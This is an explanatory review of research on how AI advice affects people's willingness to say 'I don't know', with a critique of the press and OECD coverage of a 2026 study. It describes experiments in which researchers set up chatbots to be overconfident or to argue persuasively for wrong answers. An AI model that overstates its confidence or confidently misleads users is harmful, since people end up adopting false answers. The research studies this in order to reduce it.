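Marcoccia and colleagues tested only one remedy, paying people for accuracy, and it raised the rate of "I don't know" answers only slightly among people with AI. Other researchers have tried changing the AI's replies, the order in which people see them, or what people know about the AI. The trials described below measured whether people reject wrong advice but did not count "I don't know" answers, and someone who rejects "grey" may type "yellow" rather than "I don't know".

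A remedy could lower people's confidence in the AI's answer, raise their answering threshold, or change the effort needed to check it. Payment can raise the threshold, while the remedies below act mainly on confidence and checking.

### Less trust or better-placed trust

Suppose an AI gives 100 replies and half of them are correct. A user makes a good decision by accepting a correct reply or rejecting a wrong one.

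| | 50 right replies | 50 wrong replies | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 40 accepted, 10 rejected | 30 accepted, 20 rejected | 60 |
| Less trust in every reply | 30 accepted, 20 rejected | 20 accepted, 30 rejected | 60 |
| Better-placed trust | 40 accepted, 10 rejected | 20 accepted, 30 rejected | 70 |

Trusting the advice less doesn't help here, because the user rejects as much additional good advice as bad. If 80 of the 100 replies were right and the user accepted the same proportions, less trust would cut good decisions from 72 to 60. Nearly all the advice on the film questions was wrong, so even a remedy that made people reject everything would look like a success.

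*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) measured reactions to right and wrong advice separately. The researchers asked 400 people to answer two logic questions from the US law school admission test and to estimate the number of beans in two photos of jars. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o that the researchers had made good or bad at random, and answered again. One group saw the ordinary advice. For the other groups, the researchers added a warning that began "Remember to verify this information", highlighted the words the model was least sure of, or left out the final answer so people had to work it out from the explanation. The table covers the logic questions on which the advice differed from a person's first answer.

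| Form of the advice | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| With a warning | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| Doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 21 |

Highlighting mostly reduced trust in everything. The warning seems to have improved people's judgment, but the evidence is weak because the improvement was only just statistically significant (*p* = .04), it was one of many comparisons, and the warning had no clear benefit on the bean jars. None of the three changes significantly improved people's final answers.

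Bo and colleagues judged each remedy by the ratio of the two acceptance rates, which can be misleading. In the invented example, less trust raises that ratio from 1.33 (80/60) to 1.5 (60/40), even though the user makes no more good decisions.

### When the AI expresses doubt

If a chatbot said the turtle was most likely grey but that it was only 30% sure, a user who believed it would be about 30% sure too. With ten cents to gain for a right answer and ten to lose for a wrong one, that user should write "I don't know". Stated doubt works by lowering users' confidence, and it may also prompt them to check the answer. But it helps them tell right advice from wrong only if the AI expresses more doubt when it is wrong.

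In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with saved replies from GPT-4o-mini, four right and four wrong. One group saw plain replies, and the others saw the model's uncertainty displayed in one of three ways. Everyone could open links and search the web before answering.

| Uncertainty display | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
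|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score for the whole reply | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| A score for each step of the reasoning | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Shading on individual words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

No display significantly improved accuracy or people's ability to tell right replies from wrong ones. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often overall. One likely reason for the poor results is that models tend to be confident even when they are wrong, so their confidence scores are a weak guide.

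Scores for each step made people less sure of their own answers, but they also clicked about 40% fewer links and searched the web about a quarter less than the group with plain replies. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the display seemed to give people enough information to judge the reply without looking elsewhere. Confidence also fell by only 0.3 points on a five-point scale, or roughly 7 points out of 100. A similar fall in the film study would have left average confidence near 70, still well above the 50% threshold.

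The wording of doubt may matter. Villavicencio and colleagues cite earlier work in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but...". *Are You Really Sure?*, a 2024 experiment, found that displaying an AI's confidence made people follow both bad and good advice less often, with no significant change in accuracy.

### When overstated confidence helped

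A well-known result suggested that AI systems should sometimes express less doubt than they have. Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022) describes experiments in which people answered either-or questions, such as which art period a painting came from. They marked their answer on a slider, saw an AI's prediction and could then move the slider. For about half the participants, the researchers exaggerated the AI's confidence, for example from 70% to 80%. This improved accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the task.

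Exaggerating the AI's confidence worked because the AI was better than the participants, who tended to ignore advice given with modest confidence. This was the opposite of the "less trust" remedy. Participants accepted more wrong advice, but the benefit of the extra right advice they accepted outweighed the harm. The slider had a midpoint labeled "Unsure", but Stanford HAI does not report how often people chose it.

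Later research has found that exaggerated confidence can also do harm. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to identify cities from photos with an AI that was right 70% of the time. When the AI's stated confidence also averaged 70%, seeing its advice raised people's accuracy by 11.9 points. The gain was 7.2 points when its stated confidence averaged 80%, and 6.5 points when it averaged 60%. Only about a quarter of the people who worked with the overconfident AI noticed its overconfidence.

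The principle behind the Stanford result still holds when an AI is usually right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right on 75% of trials. Adding explanations and separate advice for each type of data raised the share of good decisions from 61.8% to 66.9%, because people followed the AI more often, not because they got better at spotting its mistakes. Following the film study's AI more often would have produced more wrong answers.

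### When the AI declines to answer

When an AI declines to answer, the user has nothing to copy, so their confidence should stay where it would have been without AI. The system filters out bad advice so the user doesn't have to. This works only if the system can detect when it is likely to be wrong, and if users infer nothing from the lack of an answer.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, found that people draw conclusions from an AI's failure to give an answer. They asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with severe breathing problems, which could have up to three causes. The clinicians worked first alone and then with an AI that estimated how likely each cause was. For one group, the researchers replaced the AI's wrong estimates, and a few right ones, with the message "the model defers to you".

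| For the causes the AI mostly got wrong | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI's estimate shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI's estimate withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the estimates stopped clinicians from giving extra unneeded treatments, but they still missed too many needed ones. They may have taken a withheld estimate as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean that. Real systems would probably be worse at choosing which estimates to withhold, because they wouldn't already know the correct diagnoses, as the researchers did.

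In the film study, a chatbot that declined to name the turtle's color might similarly have made people less willing to guess. More people would then have answered "I don't know", possibly including some who would otherwise have correctly guessed "green".

Declining to answer can also change how people treat the advice an AI does give. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 455 people made eight personal finance decisions. For one group, the AI introduced itself as a selective adviser and gave no advice on two of the earlier decisions. On the last two decisions, people in this group who rated their own financial skills highly accepted 53% of the AI's advice, compared with 38% for their counterparts in a group whose AI always gave advice. Among everyone else, the figures were 68% and 73%, a difference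 that could be due to chance.

The researchers link the rise among self-rated experts to having less advice to weigh, which made the task feel less demanding. All the advice was sound, so it isn't clear whether these people would also have accepted more bad advice. If so, a chatbot that sometimes admitted ignorance would be more dangerous when it was confidently wrong.

### Answering before seeing the advice

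An interface can hide the AI's reply until the user has entered their own answer. Copying the reply then saves less effort, because the user has already had to think, and they have an answer to check the reply against. If the two differ, they have to decide whether to change their mind. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes this as a form of "cognitive forcing", a term for designs that make people engage with a decision before they accept an AI's advice.

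The evidence for cognitive forcing is mixed. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), in one-off decisions these designs have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have. But three of them failed in an experiment where 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and they did worst among participants who least enjoyed hard thinking.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice is not enough by itself to stop people from accepting wrong advice. Everyone in Bo and colleagues' experiment answered first, and those who saw ordinary advice still accepted 56% of the wrong advice that contradicted their first answer. They might have accepted even more without that step, but the experiment had no group that skipped it.

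In the film study, this design would probably protect right answers better than "I don't know" answers. A fan who had already typed "green" would have a reason to question "grey", but someone who had typed "I don't know" would have no answer of their own to compare with the AI's, and adopting the AI's would feel like learning the answer. Researchers could test this by recording people's answers before and after they see the AI's reply and counting how many keep "I don't know".

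### Warnings and training

A general warning lowers a user's confidence in every reply, because it doesn't identify which ones are wrong. It can help people judge which replies to trust only if it makes them check the replies or think harder about whether they make sense.

Most respondents to the survey in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) already knew that AI makes errors, and they gave low ratings to warnings such as "AI can make mistakes". They preferred direct instructions such as "double-check for accuracy", but people may not act on the wording they prefer. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) argues that disclaimers create overconfidence, but it relies on ratings from only 52 people and did not measure whether they read the disclaimers.

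People can also ignore a clear warning. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, told students that their adviser "may not always be correct" and asked them to think critically. The adviser was GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. Despite the warning, and after first giving their own answer, students who never learned which answers were right adopted the adviser's answer to a fifth question 89% of the time, even though it had been wrong on the previous four. The experiment had no unwarned group, so it can't show whether the warning had some effect.

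Training could lower people's confidence more selectively than a warning. Someone who learns that models tend to guess at details few people write about could recognize the turtle question as risky and trust that reply less, while still trusting the AI on the capital of France. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether such training would restore "I don't know" answers.

There is little direct evidence that training works. The physicians who took a 20-hour AI course still did worse with flawed advice, and people who claim to understand AI are not clearly better at judging their own performance with it. In Jabbour and colleagues' trial, clinicians who had previously used decision-support tools coped better when the AI withheld its estimates. But they were also older and more likely to be physicians, so experience with the tools may not be the reason.

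Trainers could teach specific habits instead of general facts about AI. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), 77 people worked with a chatbot that researchers had set up to give plausible misinformation. Those who relied on it less read the task carefully first, while those who relied on it heavily often skipped that step and copied whole paragraphs. Careful people may be more likely both to read the task first and to doubt the chatbot, so teaching someone to read first might not make them more skeptical.

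### Feedback on past errors

When feedback shows people that an AI answer they accepted was wrong, they trust the AI less and are less confident in its next answer. Jones and colleagues tested this by having students discuss five science, logic and probability questions with an AI, one at a time. In some groups, the students saw the correct answer after each conversation. The table gives the share of students who adopted the AI's answer to the fifth question when it contradicted their own.

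| Experiment | Correct answers shown | After four right answers from the AI | After four wrong answers from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: students unsure of their own answer | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2: students unsure of their own answer | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3: students sure of their own answer, and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3: students sure of their own answer, and right | No | 38% | 48% |

The AI's record made no significant difference to students' trust unless they received feedback, in which case they trusted the unreliable AI much less. The comparison in Experiment 3 is the strongest evidence because the researchers randomly decided who received feedback.

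Feedback had a serious side effect. In Experiment 3 the AI was always wrong on the fifth question, so the 67% are students who, because the AI had been right before, gave up a right answer they had felt sure of. They had learned how reliable the AI had been, but not how to recognize when it was wrong. In Experiment 1, across all groups, the AI was no less persuasive on the fifth question when it argued for a false answer than when it argued for a true one.

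Students judged individual replies better when they had some knowledge of their own. The first conversations of Experiments 1 and 2 covered questions they had felt sure of. In those conversations, the AI changed their minds 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. This is little help to people asked about something they don't know, such as a film they have never seen, like *Momo*.

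People can learn to judge individual replies if right and wrong ones look different. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people each judge 50 times whether an AI was right, using only its stated confidence, and told them the result each time. One group worked with an overconfident AI. In the first ten trials, this group judged 62% of the AI's wrong answers to be right. In the last ten, they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones. This is the clearest case of better-placed trust among these studies.

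The AI's confidence was an unusually good clue in that experiment. Someone who had fully learned the pattern could have identified its errors 97% of the time. In a fourth group, where the AI was more likely to be wrong when it was more confident, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern. The film study's replies had no such clue. Feedback could have taught participants to distrust this AI on film details, which might have brought back some "I don't know" answers. But it would have done little to help them spot the one reply that correctly called the turtle green.

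Even with feedback and an explicit warning, people may not get better at telling an AI's right advice from its wrong advice. In a second experiment with 126 people, Li, Yang and their colleagues showed participants the results of practice tasks and told them whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or accurate in its stated confidence. About three-quarters of the group with the overconfident AI now recognized the problem. The group followed wrong advice less often but also rejected right advice more often, and its overall results did not significantly improve.

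Outside the laboratory, this kind of feedback is often missing. Jones and colleagues point out that the consequences of bad financial or career advice can be slow to appear, and even then it can be hard to tell whether the advice caused them.

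## How the press and public received the study

The study became international news within a week. Marcoccia and colleagues posted their preprint on 15 July 2026, and the technology news sites The Register and The Next Web reported it on 19 July. TechRadar followed on 20 July with *'For humans, the capacity to say, 'I don't know,' is very important'*, which credited The Register. The same day, RedUSERS covered the study in Spanish (*Con las IA es más difícil decir “no lo se”*), Hi-News.ru in Russian (*ИИ дает быстрый ответ, но забирает у нас одну важную привычку*) and DoNews in Chinese (*研究发现AI建议削弱人类承认“我不知道”的能力*).

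RT en Español published *La trampa de confiar en las respuestas de IA* (2026) on 21 July, and the Hungarian site PCWPlus.hu published *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek* on 22 July. Digital Trends followed on 28 July with Priyadarshini's *Study says relying on AI can turn doubt into false confidence* (2026), and the Romanian site HotNews on 29 July with Dumitrescu's *Chatboturile AI au un efect periculos, dar pe care nici nu-l realizăm* (2026). HuffPost Greece published an article about AI and "I don't know" answers on 13 September, Orfanidou's *Πόσο δύσκολο είναι να πούμε απλά «δεν ξέρω» στην εποχή της AI* (2026).

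Several outlets probably took their figures from earlier news stories rather than from the paper. The Next Web, DoNews and ProPakistani's *AI is Making People 3x More Stupid But 2x More Confident* all give the same three pairs of numbers, although each pair comes from a different set of participants. The paper's abstract contains none of these percentages, and its discussion puts only the accuracy and confidence figures together. All three outlets also give the baseline group's pooled accuracy as 27%, although the paper's figure is 27.5%, which most people would round to 28%.

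DoNews also repeated The Next Web's claim that payment raised "I don't know" answers from 3% to 8%, which is misleading because the 3% came from a different experiment. The mistake is small, but it shows why several news stories with the same numbers may be no more reliable than one.

### What Capraro told reporters

The English-language stories quote one author, Valerio Capraro. According to The Next Web, he said that "people became much worse" and were twice as confident. He also said that being able to say "I don't know" matters because it "represents the recognition of the limits of our own knowledge". TechRadar used part of the same remark as its headline, so both sites may have taken it from The Register's interview. RT en Español attributed a very similar statement to "experts".

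"Much worse" is accurate for these six questions, but the data don't support it as a general statement about people who use AI, because the authors picked questions that their AI would get wrong.

The Next Web reported that Capraro is particularly worried about children, who are growing up with AI before they have learned to think critically. The study recruited its participants through Prolific, which accepts only adults, so it included no children.

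The study's main outcome was how often people withheld an answer. Without payment, adults who could see recorded AI replies withheld only 1% to 3% of their answers, so children could hardly have withheld fewer. Capraro's worry makes more sense as a claim about development, that someone who always has an answer available may never get used to noticing what they don't know. The study can't test that claim, because it had adults answer six questions in one sitting. Researchers could test it by giving some school classes an AI assistant for a year, taking it away, and counting how often the pupils say "I don't know" compared with other classes.

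Some reporters made similar claims about adults. Hi-News.ru said that the more often people turn to AI, the less often they admit ignorance. The Next Web ended its story by suggesting that people are learning from AI products never to say "I don't know". But the authors did not compare frequent users with occasional ones, and they excluded anyone who had taken part in an earlier experiment. They measured what people do when an AI answer is available, not how months of use affect them. In Studies 3 and 4, paying ten cents a question was enough to bring back some "I don't know" answers, which is slight evidence against a lost habit.

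At the end of the paper, Marcoccia and colleagues write that the future of human judgment may depend "less on making AI more accurate" than on keeping people ready to recognize the limits of their knowledge. They never varied the AI's accuracy, so they have no evidence about which matters more. On the study's six questions, a more accurate AI would have prevented most of the wrong answers.

### Headlines that left out the wrong advice

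Most of the headlines described an effect of AI in general. This table gives the main part of each one, translated where necessary.

| Outlet or writer | Headline | Did the headline mention wrong advice? |
|---|---|---|
| The Next Web | AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident | No |
| ProPakistani | AI is making people 3x more stupid but 2x more confident | No |
| RedUSERS | With AI it is harder to say "I don't know" | No |
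| Hi-News.ru | AI gives a quick answer but takes away an important habit | No |
| RT en Español | The trap of trusting AI answers | No |
| PCWPlus.hu | Wrong AI advice made people three times less accurate | Yes |
| Priyadarshini | Relying on AI can turn doubt into false confidence | No |
| Dumitrescu | AI chatbots no longer let us say "I don't know" | No |
| Orfanidou | Why we feel surer even when AI gives us wrong answers | Yes |

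The stories were often better than their headlines. ProPakistani explained that the researchers built the test around questions that AI models usually fail. TechRadar reported that they deliberately used a model with low accuracy, and Priyadarshini's summary line refers to "incorrect AI advice". But many people see only a headline, and "3x more stupid" would mislead them.

The same reasoning could have produced the opposite headline, that AI makes people almost three times as clever. With advice from ChatGPT-5.5, people would probably have got about 78% of the questions right, compared with 27% without AI. Neither headline would be justified, because when people copy an AI's answer to a question about a cartoon turtle, their score depends mainly on whether that answer is right and has little to do with their intelligence.

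PCWPlus.hu avoided most of the problem by adding the word *téves* ("wrong") to its headline. The headline still omits that the researchers had looked for questions the AI would get wrong, so readers could think the result is typical of chatbots. Dumitrescu's headline has a different fault, because participants were free to say "I don't know". The result is interesting only because they had that option.

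### Smaller mistakes

The 3% is a share of the answers given by people who had AI, but TechRadar treated it as a share of the people. The AI group in Study 1b had about 155 members, who gave about 930 answers, roughly 24 of which were "I don't know". Those 24 could have come from as few as four people, if each said it every time, or from as many as 24, about 15% of the group, if nobody said it more than once. So between 3% and 15% of the group said "I don't know" at least once. By the same reasoning, the share in the baseline group was at least 44%, and probably higher.

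TechRadar also described the 3% as people who were "uncertain about an answer that required critical thinking". The questions tested memory of details such as what Asenath's pet is, which critical thinking can't supply. People can also give an answer without being certain of it. The average confidence rating in Study 2's unpaid AI group was 76 out of 100, which leaves some room for doubt, and the authors counted hesitant guesses such as "green?" as answers. Priyadarshini's summary has the same problem, since it describes participants as "almost never admitting uncertainty".

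The payment rewarded right answers, so TechRadar was wrong to call it an incentive "to be more honest". Someone who honestly believed that the turtle was grey lost ten cents for saying so, while someone who felt sure it was green could write "I don't know" and lose nothing.

TechRadar and DoNews both reported that the researchers called for more education about AI, and DoNews added that they wanted particular attention paid to children's critical thinking. In the paper, Marcoccia and colleagues list AI education only as a subject for future research, because they don't know whether it would bring back "I don't know" answers. Capraro may have gone further in interviews, but the experiments did not test any training. DoNews also wrote that the study used "models such as Step 3.5 Flash", although that was the only model whose advice participants saw. According to a note under the DoNews story,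 an AI model generated the text automatically.

The trade blog nocode.tech's *AI advice made people 3x less accurate and 2x more confident* overstated the findings most. It reported that three people in a hundred still said "I don't know" and that everyone else "just went with whatever the AI told them". But participants in Study 2 didn't ask for the advice on about a tenth of the questions without payment, and on almost a fifth with it. The blog also gave the study's release date as 19 July, the day the news stories appeared.

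### An "AI incident" at the OECD

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a website that collects news reports of harm caused by AI. Its entry *AI Advice Reduces Human Judgment and Accuracy, Increases Overconfidence* classifies the study's experiments as an "AI incident" with psychological harm, citing "direct harm to human cognitive health".

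Nobody measured participants' health in the experiments or tested their thinking afterwards. The clearest loss was about 33 cents for the average paid participant in Study 3, if the researchers collected it.

The entry also lists "consumers" as the people affected and "education and training" as the industry, but the participants were paid volunteers and the study was unrelated to schools or training courses.

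The study is a poor fit for the monitor's incident category, because the researchers arranged the bad advice to see what people would do with it. The hazard category, which covers events that could lead to harm, would fit better, since people might well follow equally bad advice about something important. Anyone who uses the monitor's incident total to estimate how often AI hurts people would be counting this entry, even though it describes no harm outside an experiment.

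An AI system wrote the summary and the reason for the classification, and the OECD labels both as "AI generated". The page also carries a warning not to report its contents as the official view of the OECD or its member countries, so it would be wrong to write that the OECD has found that AI damages people's minds. The summary gives the figures of 44%, 3%, 27% and 9% correctly and mentions that the advice was flawed. The mistake is in the judgment that followed, which readers can check less easily than a number.

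### Recognition and skepticism

Some readers recognized themselves in the study. In *I put ChatGPT to the test* (Tom's Guide, 20 July), Amanda Caswell wrote that the study had made her realize she had stopped saying "I don't know". Her experience is a reason to take the result seriously outside the laboratory, but it can't confirm the result, because people are poor judges of how often they used to admit ignorance, and someone who has just read about the study will notice the occasions that fit it.

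A journalist who tests ChatGPT herself faces a similar limit. She can find out whether it makes mistakes, but not whether its answers would normally have ended her doubts, because she already knows to look for errors. The film study's participants had no such reason to be suspicious. This is why the study needed hundreds of people and a comparison group without AI.

The story also received 323 points and 182 comments on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, according to the blog nocode.tech. These numbers show interest rather than agreement, since people also vote for stories they want to argue about. The blog described the comments as "largely horrified", but its own headline presented the study as something that "should scare" its readers.

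A calmer post on the blog Birchtree, *Validate those AI answers, people*, called the study interesting and important, but pointed out that AI models admit they don't know something more often than they used to. This usefully corrects The Next Web, which wrote that AI products are designed "never to say 'I don't know'". For example, Google's two Gemini 4 models seldom gave a wrong answer on Artificial Analysis' test when they didn't know the right one. If chatbots used by the public did the same, people would see fewer confident wrong answers like those in the film study.

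The advice in Birchtree's title is sensible too, but the study offers little evidence about how well it works, because the authors didn't record whether anyone checked the AI's replies elsewhere.

An obvious objection is that bad advice from any source can mislead people. If a friend who claimed to know *Momo* well had told participants that the turtle was grey, many would presumably have typed "grey". The objection doesn't challenge the finding that AI advice reduced "I don't know" answers, but it undermines the idea that only AI has this effect. Marcoccia and colleagues had no group that received the same wrong answers from a person, a book or a website. They suggest, plausibly but without testing it, that AI may be riskier than a search engine because it gives one decisive answer, while a search can turn up sources that disagree.

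Researchers could settle this fairly easily by showing everyone the same recorded replies but telling one group they came from an AI, another that they came from a previous participant, and a third that they came from a film website. If "I don't know" answers disappeared equally in all three groups, the cause would be having an answer on the screen, whoever supplied it. If they disappeared mainly in the AI group, trust in AI would be the better explanation.

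### Peer review and replication

PCWPlus.hu reported that the paper was still awaiting peer review, in which other researchers check a study before a journal publishes it. The Next Web and TechRadar did not mention this. Reviewers are unlikely to overturn the main result, given how large it is, but they could correct the paper's inconsistent *p* values and ask for the accuracy on each question.

The only direct replication in the paper is Study 1b, which the authors ran themselves. Another team could repeat the basic experiment cheaply. In Study 1a, the two groups' rates of withheld answers differed by more than 0.9 standard deviations, almost twice the difference the authors had planned for. About 50 participants would give a 95% chance of detecting an effect of that size. At the authors' basic fee of £0.30 each, they would cost about £15, plus Prolific's charges.

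A replication would have to use the recorded replies rather than a live chatbot. The authors chose details that hardly anyone had written about, but they published all six answers in their paper, so a model trained on text from after July 2026 may have learned them, including that the turtle is green.
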